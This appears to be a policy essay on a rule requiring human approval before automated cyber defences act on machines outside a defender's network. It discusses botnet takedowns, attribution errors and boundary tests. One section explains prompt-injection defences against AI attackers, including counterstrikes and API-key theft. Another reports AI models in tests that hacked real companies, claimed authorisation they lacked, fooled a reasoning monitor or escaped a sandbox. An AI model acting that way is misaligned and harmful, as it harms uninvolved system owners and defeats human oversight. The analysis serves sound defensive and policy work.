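# Autonomous Cyber Defence Beyond a State's Own Networks: Automation, Human Approval and Escalation

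## What active cyber defence is, and the proposed rule for automating it

Active cyber defence covers technical measures that act on a computer attack or its source, whereas ordinary defence only hardens and monitors the target. The measures range from dropping hostile traffic at the edge of one's own network to breaking into the attacker's server and disabling it. Governments have become more willing to use the more intrusive measures. In its security strategy of December 2022, Japan announced that it would penetrate and neutralise attackers' servers, and in June 2023 the head of the Romanian Intelligence Service's cyber division made a similar statement about the control servers of foreign groups. *Active Cyber Defense* (Herpig, 2023) collects these announcements and others from Australia, Britain and Germany.

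Over the same years, defenders have handed more of their work to software, because attacks move faster than people do. Under the proposed rule, software may defend its own network without human approval, but a human must approve any automated response that reaches into somebody else's machine.

### One intrusion and the machines it passes through

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a criminal group wants the customer records of a power company. It rents a server under a false name and uses it as a command-and control server, the machine from which an attacker sends orders to infected computers. Machines that the attacker owns, rents or runs in this way are adversary infrastructure. Investigators would soon find the server if the group connected directly from it to the power company, so the group first breaks into an office computer at a dental practice in another country and routes its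 traffic through that. To the power company, the attack appears to come from the dental practice. The practice's computer is now third-party infrastructure, which means that it belongs to somebody uninvolved and serves as a relay. Military texts call such machines grey space.

If the group infects thousands of such computers and controls them together, it has a botnet, usually without the owners noticing anything.

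The power company can block the dentist's address, delete the malware and close the hole that let it in, all within its own network. It can also call its national CERT (computer emergency response team). CERTs handle incidents for a country or an organisation and exchange warnings with their counterparts abroad, so the CERT in the dentist's country can then ring the practice. Someone with the right court order can send infected machines' traffic to a sinkhole, a server that defenders run, instead of to the attacker. Somebody can also break into the dentist's computer, or go through it to the rented server, and disable what is there. It is usually called hack-back when the victim, or a firm acting for it, does this. An external response is any defensive action that affects machines outside the defender's own network.

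Before going that far, a careful defender wants to know which machine, operator and sponsor are behind the attack. This is called attribution. It takes time, and the attack may end before it is complete.

The takedown of the Coreflood botnet in April 2011 shows how these pieces fit together. Coreflood was a seven-year-old network of more than two million infected computers that harvested passwords and financial details. *Active Cyber Defense*, a 2017 book chapter by Denning and Strawser, describes how the FBI, the US Department of Justice and the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium took it down. A federal court issued a temporary restraining order that let the consortium replace the criminals' command-and-control servers with its own. When infected machines called in for instructions, the new servers sent them a command to stop the malware. The malware restarted after a reboot, but it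 then called in again and received the same command. The FBI passed the addresses of infected machines to internet providers, who could tell their customers, and Microsoft updated its removal tool. The government left the malware in place, partly for fear of damaging the computers.

After a few people made a few decisions, software acted on a very large number of machines without their owners' consent.

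### Sorting defensive actions

The distinction between passive and active defence comes from air defence, where camouflage and shelters are passive and shooting down a missile is active. Denning (2013), in *Framework and Principles for Active Cyber Defense*, applied it to computers, partly to stop people from equating active defence with hacking back. Encryption is passive, as is a firewall rule that closes an unused port, because the rule removes a weakness without addressing any particular threat. The firewall becomes part of an active defence when a detection system identifies hostile traffic and rewrites the rule to block it. By this definition, most organisations already practise active defence every day.

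Other authors use the phrase differently. Aspen Digital limits active defence to measures inside the network and contrasts it with offence. A paper from the US National Security Agency, also titled *Active Cyber Defense*, uses the term only for integrated, automated response at the speed of the attack. Herpig limits it to measures that a government carries out or orders against a specific, ongoing campaign.

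Denning's framework, in the version she published with Strawser, classifies active defences using four questions. The table applies these questions to Coreflood and to a case in Georgia, where officials had spent months fighting a Russia-based hacker who was stealing government documents. They deliberately let the hacker infect one of their computers and left a bait file containing spyware on it. When the hacker downloaded the file, the spyware switched on the hacker's webcam, and Georgia published the resulting photographs.

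| Question | Possible answers | Coreflood | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the effects fall? | Internal or external | Mostly external | Mostly internal, plus the hacker's computer |
| Did the machine's owner consent? | Cooperative or noncooperative | Noncooperative for the stop command, cooperative for removing the malware | Noncooperative for the spyware |
| What does the action do? | Share information, collect it, block activity, or pre-empt by neutralising the source | All four | Collect and block |
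| Does a person take the key steps? | Manual or automatic | Human planning, automatic stop commands | Human-laid bait, automatic spyware |

Denning and Strawser class the sharing of threat information with outsiders as external. If a rule used their definition, a program would need a human signature before sending a suspicious address to a CERT, which would delay a harmless defensive step. That is a reason to define an external response by its effects on outside machines. They also exclude retaliation from defence, because it harms the source of a past attack and does nothing to stop a present one.

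The question about automation now needs a more precise answer than it did in 2013. "Automated" covers a fixed response to a fixed trigger, such as locking an account after three wrong passwords. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, a law journal article, defines an autonomous system as software that picks particular actions "without specific human pre-approval". According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes such a system, security teams have long scripted their detection and responses, while human analysts have decided which alerts are real and which remedy is best. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) report in *SecODD* that security centres are starting to delegate this judgment too, with autonomous agents handling detection, triage and containment.

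The pressure to automate defence comes from attackers' use of automation. *BlueSTAR* cites the espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI system did 80 to 90 percent of the work against about thirty targets and humans stepped in at only four to six points. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach that autonomous agents had carried out from start to finish, in thousands of separate actions.

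*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of a NATO research group's workshop in Prague, already described partly autonomous agents that would patrol the "friendly network" and react far faster than people can. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, warns that even on its own side's network such an agent may harm a friendly computer, and proposes weighing that risk against the losses from not acting.

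### The approval rule

Under the proposed rule, a defender may let software choose and carry out defensive actions whose effects stay inside the defender's own network. A human must first approve any automated response that would affect a machine outside that network.

How strict the rule is depends on what a single approval covers. In the strictest version, a person approves each action. That would have made the Coreflood operation impossible, because two million computers were calling in, and they called again after every reboot. In a middle version, a person studies a malicious operation, approves a plan against it, and leaves the execution to software, so each campaign needs one approval. The Coreflood operation ran roughly like that, but also had a judge's order. The weakest version allows standing approval, where a person permits a whole class of actions in advance, such as sending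 a tested stop command to any machine that carries a certain strain of malware, and the software then acts without anyone reviewing the individual case.

Standing approval can amount to no rule at all, because somebody always approves a system before switching it on. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) calls for systems to escalate to a human when an action affects outside networks. It describes even fully autonomous defence as having people approve the design and its limits, though no one authorises the individual response. A drafter who accepts standing approval therefore has to say how narrow the class of actions approved in advance must be. One plausible dividing line is whether the effect can be undone. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a finding by Knack and Burke that irreversible actions need explicit authorisation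 boundaries. That would allow advance permission to send a stop command, but much less readily to wipe a disk.

The wording also leaves open which human. A night-shift analyst and a defence minister would both satisfy it.

### Nine norms that come close to it

The fullest earlier attempt at such rules is Herpig's paper, which the think tank interface published in November 2023 under its former name, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. It proposes nine non-binding norms for governments, aimed mainly at intrusive operations:

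1. Respond to a malicious operation; do not punish one.
2. Act first within your own jurisdiction, talk to allies before acting in theirs, and try to stay out of uninvolved countries.
3. Set up political, legal and oversight frameworks, assess impact beforehand and be open afterwards.
4. Remember that state practice shapes international law, and build confidence with other states, rivals included.
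5. Choose a technically excellent agency that accepts strict central control.
6. Learn the adversary's systems and methods in depth.
7. Design, buy and test the tools meticulously.
8. Keep effects as limited as possible and avoid third parties, above all supply chains and critical infrastructure.
9. Treat intrusion as a last resort.

Herpig's norms of preferring one's own jurisdiction, avoiding third parties and acting only as a last resort rest on the same idea as the proposed rule, that action outside a state's own networks is different in kind. Herpig comes closest to anticipating the rule in the norm on oversight, which would require a warrant before any intrusive measure and approval from the highest levels of government for operations outside the national jurisdiction. Under the norm on tools, Herpig accepts automation only where it is consistent with responsible control, and with extra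 safeguards, such as a human "on the loop", as the degree of automation rises.

A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene, whereas a human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it. The approval rule requires a human in the loop for every external response, but Herpig does not. Herpig also allows an agency facing imminent danger to act at once and face judicial or political review afterwards. This departs from the rule less than it seems to, because the agency skips the outside authority's permission but its own officers can still make the decision.

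Herpig also counts everything under the government's jurisdiction as home territory, including citizens' laptops, whereas the approval rule draws the line at the edge of the defender's own network. The paper's forerunner, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (2021), classifies machines by the country they are in, regardless of who owns them. This is a poor guide to whom a response might hurt, because it puts an innocent family's router in the attacker's country in the same category as the attacker's own server.

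### The rule and its two sets of opponents

The best reason for the approval rule is that mistakes outside the home network harm people who had no say in using the software. If software wrongly isolates a server at home, it first harms the organisation that chose it, which can usually reverse the action. Wrongly disabling the dentist's computer harms someone who agreed to nothing, in a country whose government may take the act for an attack. Attackers can also exploit a predictable automated response. Panigrahi (2023) points out that they may want to provoke a particular action to test what a system can do. The argument is weakest where the home network runs a hospital or a power grid, since an error there also harms outsiders.

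Some would also allow machine-speed action abroad. Their best argument is that approval protects nobody if it arrives after the damage. Denning and Strawser give the example of an attack meant to make a power generator explode. They argue that an automated response that blocks it without unnecessary harm is morally better than a manual one that comes too late. They note that the US Defense Department exempted some cyber actions from its 2012 requirements for human control of automated weapons. However, they would forbid automation where it carries too great a risk of impermissible harm, even if that makes the defence useless. The generator example also doesn't show a need for automated action abroad, because the operator could block that attack on its own network, where the approval rule already allows autonomy. Supporters need a case in which only action on an outside machine, within seconds,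 averts the harm. Large floods of junk traffic come closest, but victims of those often ask upstream providers to drop the packets.

The opposite camp wants no intrusive action abroad at all, with or without a minister's approval. Its best argument is that intrusion seldom achieves anything defensive. Denning and Strawser themselves say, in discussing hacking back, that blocking packets, removing malware and fixing vulnerabilities stop an attack without entering anyone's system. The 2021 Stiftung Neue Verantwortung paper quotes a George Washington University study that says stolen data probably exists in many copies, so breaking in to retrieve it risks escalation for an uncertain gain. A minister's approval does not change either point. Much of the published support for this view, however, concerns companies rather than states. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Additional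 Note to the Norm Against Offensive Cyber Operations by Non-State Actors* (2018) would bar non-state actors from offensive operations, and the Carnegie Endowment (2017) wanted principles for firms' active defence that would exclude hacking back. The argument is strong against retrieval and revenge, but weaker against action on botnets. A victim who blocks a botnet's traffic at home leaves everyone else exposed, while the Coreflood takedown stopped the malware at almost no risk to the infected machines.

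### What a drafter has to settle

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, a response confined to the state's own networks needs no approval, and if a telephone call solves the problem, nobody has to work out a legal justification for going further.

1. Where does the defender's own network end?
2. Whom would the response hit, and what could it break?
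3. Would a request to a CERT, a hosting firm or a carrier do the job instead?
4. If not, what legal ground is there for acting on that machine abroad? One candidate is the countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop.
5. Who approves, on what evidence, and can they decide before the moment passes?
6. Who may hold standing approval? Soldiers are the pressing case under the US doctrine of defend forward, which means disrupting hostile activity at its source before it reaches American networks.
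7. May private companies act outside their own networks at all?
8. Should retaliation ever be automatic?
9. Where could states agree on such a rule, and how could one of them check that another keeps it?

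## Deciding where a state's own network ends

The approval rule works only if someone has decided, before the software acts, where the defender's own network ends. A ministry that kept all its computers in one building could treat the cable leaving the building as the boundary. Today the boundary is harder to locate, because a ministry may rent servers from a foreign company, hire contractors who bring their own laptops, and let an allied government's specialists into its systems.

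A drafter could use any of five tests. The simplest is ownership, under which a machine is inside the network if the defender owns it. Under an authorisation test, a machine is inside if whoever is entitled to control it has permitted the defender to act on it. This permission is separate from the human approval that the rule demands, which comes from the defender's side. Under a territorial test, the network ends at the national border. An administrative test depends on who runs the machine from day to day, installing its software and holding the administrator's password. The fifth test depends on where the effect of an action falls, regardless of which machine carries it out.

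### Six hard cases

In the table, the defender is a government cyber agency that protects the country's ministries. Each case includes an action because the answer often depends on what the defender does.

| Case and action | Owner | Authorisation | Territory | Administrator | Where the effect falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a server that holds a ministry's data in a foreign cloud | Outside | Inside, under the rental contract | Outside | Split between ministry and cloud firm | The ministry's data and services |
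| Isolating an infected computer at a private power company at home | Outside | Inside only if the company agrees | Inside | Outside | The company and its customers |
| Wiping a contractor's laptop abroad | Outside | Inside if the contract allows wiping | Outside | Inside if the ministry manages the laptop | The contractor's files |
| Deleting malware from an ally's network, by invitation | Outside | Inside, within the terms of the invitation | Outside | Outside | The ally's machines |
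| Answering infected machines that contact the agency's sinkhole | Inside | Inside for the sinkhole, missing for the infected machines | Inside | Inside | Nowhere else if the sinkhole only records; the infected machines if it sends commands |
| Blocking foreign addresses at a ministry's own gateway | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Foreign users, who lose access |

Ownership is a poor test of where a state's network ends because it can be too strict or too permissive. Under this test, the agency would need signed approval to shut down the ministry's rented server, because a cloud company owns the hardware. But it could send commands through the sinkhole to any number of strangers' computers without that approval, because it owns the sinkhole.

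Defining a state's own network by territory raises the same problem with the sinkhole, and it also includes every private computer in the country. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete web shells, small programs that intruders leave behind so that they can get back in, from hundreds of mail servers that American organisations had failed to clean up. The servers were in the United States, but their owners had not consented. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, whose scheme sorts machines by country, discusses this case and warns against assuming that an operation is cooperative just because it helps the owner. Its scheme therefore records the owner's cooperation separately from the machine's location. It also acknowledges that location may be hard to use, since one botnet can spread over the home country, allied countries, the attacker's country and uninvolved ones, and a false trail can make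 investigators mistake one for another. Territory still matters because acting on a machine abroad may infringe the host state's sovereignty, even if the machine's owner agrees.

An administrative test works better for rented servers and managed laptops. But it depends on who actually controls a machine, and a break-in changes that. An agency that hacked into the dentist's computer and set a new administrator password could then claim to administer it.

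Authorisation gives sensible results in the first four cases, because anyone who has invited the defender in has had a say in the risk. Requiring it need not slow the defence either, since the power company can sign an agreement with the agency years before an attack, or run autonomous defences on its own network without involving the agency.

A test based only on authorisation can miss effects on other people's machines, as the sinkhole shows. The defender has authorised itself to use its own server, and nobody will think to ask the owners of the infected machines unless the rule first requires considering the effect on those machines. If the machines call in on their own and the sinkhole only records the calls, nothing on them changes. In the takedown of the Emotet botnet in January 2021, however, investigators altered the malware on victims' computers so that it reported to a server set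 up to collect evidence. Even if the server belonged to the authorities, the alteration took place on other people's machines.

Effect alone cannot determine where a state's network ends, because it identifies the machine to ask about but not whether that machine is inside. Taken literally, it is also far too broad, because it would include a foreigner losing access to a ministry's website. If every dropped packet needed human approval, automated defence would stop. A workable rule has to count only effects on the outside machine itself: changing its data or programs, taking control of it, or extracting information that it would not give to an ordinary website. Losing access to a service can do real harm, but the foreign user's computer still works as it did before.

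### Defences that wait for the intruder

Some defences act on an intruder's machine, but only once the intruder triggers them. A tracking beacon is a link or small program hidden in a file. When a thief copies the file and opens it elsewhere, the beacon contacts the defender and reveals the address of the thief's machine. The think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung counts beacons as active defence if the defender plants them in its own network, for instance in a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract intruders. Defenders can use beacons before they have attributed an attack, because beacons help with attribution. But the think tank's description also covers beacons that do more to the machine than reveal its address, like the Georgian bait file that switched on a hacker's webcam.

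A beacon that makes the reader's software fetch a picture from a server reveals roughly what any visit to a website reveals, and there is a fair case for treating it as internal. A beacon that installs or runs a program is an external response, even though the thief carried it across the border. The defender also can't choose who opens the stolen file, and that person may be a journalist with leaked documents or a foreign investigator. Nobody can step in when the file opens, so a person would have to approve such a beacon before the defender plants it.

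A defender can also try to manipulate an attacker that is an AI agent. The agent sends a command to its target, reads the reply and decides what to do next. The defender writes that reply and can include an instruction, which the agent may follow. This is called prompt injection, and it is better known as an attack on AI systems than as a defence against them.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a system called Mantis that exploits this weakness. Mantis sets up decoys next to the real services, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a login page with an obvious flaw. It plants its instruction only after the visitor has exploited a decoy, which gives some assurance that the visitor is hostile. The agent also turned out to be easier to steer once it had made some progress. The instruction is in text that terminals and browsers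 don't display, so a human visitor doesn't see it, but the agent reads it in the raw reply. It consists of a message that the agent has almost succeeded, followed by the next step to take. In the experiments this worked better than the usual order to ignore all previous instructions.

The next step depends on what the defender wants. In the stalling version, or tarpit, the agent enters an endless fake file system with promising folder names. Each listing can contain thousands of folders, which runs up the attacker's bill for using the language model. In the counterstrike version, the agent downloads and runs a script that gives the defender remote control of the machine running the agent. According to the paper, a human defender could then take over, or an automated server could seize the attacker's machines or collect intelligence. The researchers tested Mantis in closed environments against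 agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time. They counted a defence as successful only if the attack failed and the sabotage succeeded, and they report an effectiveness above 95 percent.

Effect separates the two versions where ownership, territory and administration can't, because in both the defender only answers from its own machine. The counterstrike takes over a computer without its owner's consent, and the attacker may be running the agent on a relay like the dentist's. The tarpit keeps the agent busy on the defender's own decoy and can reasonably run without approval, although a careless design could still reach a bystander. Pasquini and colleagues also mention wasting the attacker's resources by having the agent scan fictitious machines, and a wrong address would point the scan at a real one. Software could start the tarpit at once and hold the agent there while a person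 decides whether to approve the counterstrike.

Later results make an exemption for counterstrikes less attractive. According to *Rouxii* (2026), Ayzenshteyn and co-authors protected eleven test machines with false credentials and looping traps in 2025 and reported complete success. Most of their techniques needed no prompt injection. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers have been training models to resist planted instructions. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested a decoy that adapts to the agent's behaviour and eventually asks for the agent's API key, the credential it uses to pay for its language model. In 48 runs with eight attacking agents, the agents' success rate against the real target fell only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. The decoy obtained a key in nine runs, all with the same two agents. Several agents running on Claude models recognised the request as an attempt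 to steal the key and refused, and another agent kept its key where its hacking tools could not reach it.

The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2024 figure, and three runs per combination of agent and model is a small sample. Still, the keys came mostly from the weaker models, and attackers can learn to avoid the decoys. *Say Shibboleth* reports that the attacking agent Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its prompt listed telltale clues, and in 19 percent when it did not. A counterstrike therefore seems to work best against the attackers that ordinary defences are most likely to stop anyway.

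### Whether an AI agent can recognise the edge

An autonomous defender that follows an intruder from machine to machine would have to notice when it is about to leave its own side's network. Several AI companies found in 2026 that their models could miss such a boundary. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden information. In Anthropic's cases, the models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they entered the systems of real organisations.

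Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). None of the prompts had stated which systems were in scope. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional company in its exercise. Its written reasoning described the company's site as real, but the model treated the site as part of the exercise because it was reachable and the name matched. No drafter would accept those two criteria as a test of scope.

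Anthropic then replayed parts of the episode with small changes to see what would have stopped the model. With no changes, the model acted against the real site in about 69 percent of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference; the rate was 67 percent. A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the site without altering anything. A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access lowered the rate to zero.

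Explicit statements about authorisation thus had a large effect on the model's behaviour, while signs that somebody else owned the system had very little. That is encouraging for an authorisation test, but the model hardly ever applied one unprompted, and its reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5 percent of replays. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, the model answered yes in 75 percent of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

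Other models failed differently. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and clearer signs that they were real changed its actions little until the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September the company had concluded that the models were also reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

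Meta's case became public in August, and a company spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by the testing firm Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google's case followed in September. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and again the exercise's fictional company shared a name with a real one (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that the company did not consider the behaviour misaligned (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Stopping then was too late to satisfy an approval rule, which requires the agent to stop before it enters a system.

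These cases are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would be, because Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's all involved Irregular's environments, and the same mistakes lie behind all three. The models were also told to break into something, which a defensive agent normally would not be. But an agent told to stop an intruder has a similar reason to treat the next machine it can reach as part of its job.

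If one of the real companies in these incidents had been running Mantis's counterstrike, the intruder in its decoy would have been a stray model under test. A successful counterstrike would have taken over a computer in a test environment whose operators did not know they were attacking anyone.

### Putting the edge in the network

States should enforce the boundary with controls that the agent can't reinterpret. If the network blocks every outgoing connection except those on a list, a defensive agent doesn't need to understand why the dentist's computer is off limits. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a move toward such controls. The company says it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, to verify the isolation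 before each evaluation, and to run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model leaves its scope. Its own computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default.

Instructions still belong in the design, but they aren't enough. Anthropic advises writing boundaries as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the surroundings, which may be false. In Anthropic's later simulations, one of which had no solution inside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was the most prone of the tested models to act against outsiders. It took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs of one re-created exercise, and two newer models misbehaved in roughly 30 percent. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning can also fail. One of Anthropic's would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. Checking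 the destination of each connection against a list avoids that problem.

*REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a check could fit into an autonomous defender. One component plans a response and another carries it out. Before each planned action is carried out, a set of rules written by the organisation's administrators allows, denies or replaces it based on the action, its source and its target. To apply the approval rule, the administrators could add a register of the machines that the defender may act on and the actions permitted on each. Any action not covered by the register would go to a person.

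Network controls also have gaps. An agent may break through them, as OpenAI's did when it exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). That agent was involved in the episode in which OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face. A list of permitted destinations also does little about defences that wait for another machine to connect. A decoy's planted text or a sinkhole's command can travel as a reply on that connection, and a firewall that blocks new outgoing connections will usually let replies through. These defences need controls on what the software can send. The simplest is to keep counterstrike scripts and removal commands off the system until a person releases them.

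### Combining authorisation with effect

The most usable definition combines two of the tests. A defensive action is internal if whoever is entitled to control each affected machine has authorised the defender to take that kind of action on it. Any other action is an external response. Under this definition, the agency can automatically shut down the ministry's rented server and block foreign addresses at the gateway, but it needs human approval before its sinkhole sends a command or its decoy takes over an intruder's machine.

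Much depends on who is "entitled to control" a system, and that is not always clear. An allied government can invite the agency into its own ministries' networks, but it probably cannot consent on behalf of a private hospital in its territory. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung looks for cooperation from both the owners and their governments, and a cautious drafter would ask for both. A contractor may have agreed to let the ministry wipe a laptop without realising that this would also delete personal files, such as family photographs.

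A legislature could also authorise the agency by statute to act on every computer in the country, which would in effect restore the territorial test. It would be better to treat a statute or warrant as grounds for a human to approve an external response, and to keep the definition of the network unchanged. The FBI's removal of the web shells would then correctly count as an external response that people had approved.

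Shared hardware causes a smaller problem, because shutting down one rented server may disturb other customers of the same cloud company, and the ministry can't consent for them. The drafter has to decide how much of this disturbance counts as an effect. The agency also often won't know who controls a machine, particularly one used as a relay in somebody else's attack. The software should then treat the machine as outside the state's network, since an unidentified owner can't have authorised anything.

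## Estimating whom a response would hit and what it could break

A person has to approve any response that counts as external, and to do so needs an estimate of whom it would reach and what it could do to their machines. This estimate is uncertain because a defender usually knows an outside machine only from the traffic it sends.

### Five responses, from tracing to destruction

The table lists five external responses, starting with the one that interferes least with the outside machine.

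| Response | Whom it affects | Can the defender undo it? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing traffic to its source by probing outside machines | Owners of the relays on the route | There is usually nothing to repair, but the defender can't unlearn what it saw | The trail ends at a relay, or a false address leads to a bystander |
| Seizing a command-and-control server | The attacker, the hosting firm and any other customers on the machine | Mostly, by handing the server back | The attacker has a spare server, or doesn't need one |
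| Sending infected machines a command to uninstall the malware | Everyone who owns an infected machine | Hardly, and the deletion may destroy evidence | The command crashes some machines, or the malware returns through the same hole |
| Entering third-party devices to remove malware or install a patch | Owners who had no part in the attack | Partly: a restart may cure a crash but won't restore lost data | The software mistakes one device for another, or overloads the network |
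| Destroying the attacker's system | The attacker and anyone else who depends on the machine | No, unless a backup exists | The machine belongs to somebody else, or the attacker has copies |

More destructive responses don't necessarily affect more people. The stop command in the Coreflood takedown went to a very large number of computers and did little to each, whereas wiping one server ruins one machine completely. An approver needs to know both the number of machines affected and the likely damage to each. The same response can also hurt different people. Seizing a command-and-control server mostly hurts the criminals if they rented it for themselves, but if they hid it on a school's web server, the school loses its website as well.

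Attackers have also made seizing servers less useful. Keromytis (2017), in *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)*, a briefing for the US military research agency DARPA, notes that botnet operators have moved from central servers to control through social networks or peer-to-peer links, in which infected machines pass orders to one another. With no central server to seize, a defender has to act on the infected machines to stop the botnet, and most of these belong to uninvolved people. The gentlest method is an uninstall command, if the malware has a self-delete function, as it did in the PlugX clean-up. But the defender must first control the channel that carries the malware's orders, or else break into the devices.

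### How many alarms are real

The defender's software first has to decide whether an attack is under way. This is harder than one would expect from a good detector's accuracy, because attacks are rare.

Suppose that a ministry's network handles 10 million connections a day and that 10 of them are hostile. (A real network receives far more crude scanning than that; the 10 stand for intrusions serious enough to answer abroad.) The software detects all 10 and raises a false alarm for only one harmless connection in 100,000. With almost 10 million harmless connections, that makes about 100 false alarms a day, so the share of alarms that are real is

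10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9%.

If a ministry receives 10 million harmless connections and 10 attacks a day, software that detects every attack and judges 99.999 percent of harmless connections correctly will still raise about 100 false alarms a day, or ten of every eleven alarms. Blocking those connections at the ministry's own gateway would cut off about 100 legitimate visitors a day until somebody corrected the mistake, whereas entering the machines at the other end would mean breaking into about 100 innocent machines a day.

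For 99 percent of the alarms to be real, the software would have to cut its false alarms to one in 100 million connections. A second check is easier to build. If it wrongly confirms only one in 100 of the false alarms, one false alarm a day remains and about 91 percent of the confirmed alarms are real. That result depends on the two checks making errors independently. If both rely on the sender's address, a forged address will mislead both, and an attacker who wants to provoke a response will try to fool every check at once.

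### Machine, operator and sponsor

Even when an alarm is real, it doesn't identify the attacker. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes three meanings of attribution: to a machine, to the person pressing the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. Which one matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A defender can send a stop command knowing only that a machine carries a certain strain of malware. A prosecutor needs to identify the person pressing the keys, and a government that wants to penalise another state needs to identify the party ultimately responsible. Anyone who proposes to destroy an attacker's system has to know at least that the machine is the attacker's, which its address alone can't establish.

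Relays hide the attacker's own machine. In the power company's case, the logs show the dentist's computer. To trace the attack one step further, an investigator needs records from that computer, which is in another country, and those records may lead to another relay.

Attackers can also misdirect an automatic response by spoofing, which means putting a false return address on the packets they send. Replies go to the false address, so spoofing is awkward for stealing files but suits a flood of junk traffic, which needs no reply. An attacker can choose an address that directs the response at a hospital or a third country. Edward Snowden raised this objection in 2014 to MonsterMind, an alleged American system for automatic retaliation.

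Even a correctly identified machine may have had several users. The criminals rented their server under a false name, they may have bought access to the power company from another group, and many others may use the same tools. Investigators therefore look for habits, such as working hours, language errors and reused pieces of code. An attacker who knows which habits they look for can imitate somebody else's and so mislead investigators about both the attacker and the sponsor.

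One documented example is Olympic Destroyer, malware that struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a destructive program that stole passwords and spread by itself. According to press reports the article cites, the attack shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi before the opening ceremony and took the Games' website offline.

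Kaspersky's automated similarity system compared the malware's Rich header with those of other files. A Rich header records the tools used to build a program and can serve as a fingerprint of its author. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky as saying that the fingerprint was a "100% match" with earlier malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, and matched no other file known to the company. Some similarities in the attackers' methods also suggested Lazarus.

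The match was a forgery. Kaspersky's researchers found inconsistencies while investigating at an affected site in South Korea, so they checked each feature by hand and found that the header didn't fit the code it was attached to, according to a company release that IT Voice reprinted. Securelist concludes that the malware's developers deliberately copied the header from Lazarus samples. The two programs did have similar file-deletion routines, but Securelist considers this only a weak link.

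The 100 percent measured how closely two fingerprints matched, and an automated defender that treated it as the probability of North Korean guilt would have aimed its response at the wrong country. Kaspersky published *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) on 9 March, about a month after the attack. In October 2020, the British government publicly blamed Russia for attacks on the Games, according to the references in *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Automating a response that depends on knowing the sponsor therefore gains little, because responding within seconds makes little difference when identifying the sponsor has taken weeks or years.

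### AI and attribution

The events of 2025 and 2026 have affected the middle layer most. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes the perpetrator as "often a human being", but that is becoming less true. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people stepped in at only a few points. An AI agent doesn't work regular hours or make the mistakes in English that a Russian speaker would. It probably has habits of its own, but other agents running on the same model share them, so these habits may identify the model but not the person using it.

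The company that runs the model can sometimes supply the missing information, because it has records of the account and of what the customer asked for. This helps only if the attacker uses a commercial service. Someone who runs an openly available model on rented or stolen machines leaves no such records with a company that would share them.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 raises a problem with the third layer too. The agents were OpenAI's models, one of which had reached the internet during a test. The operator was software, and the party ultimately responsible was a company that had not ordered an attack. A defender who correctly traced the intrusion through all three layers could still have mistaken it for a hostile act, when calling OpenAI would have been more useful than striking its machines.

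Governments are also funding ways to avoid attribution. DARPA's *Signature Management using Operational Knowledge and Environments (SMOKE)* (2021) announced a programme to generate "evasive cyber infrastructure" designed from the start to resist attribution. If such tools work, a capable state can disguise each operation separately, and the clues that exposed one will be of little help in attributing the next.

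### A design for entering other people's devices

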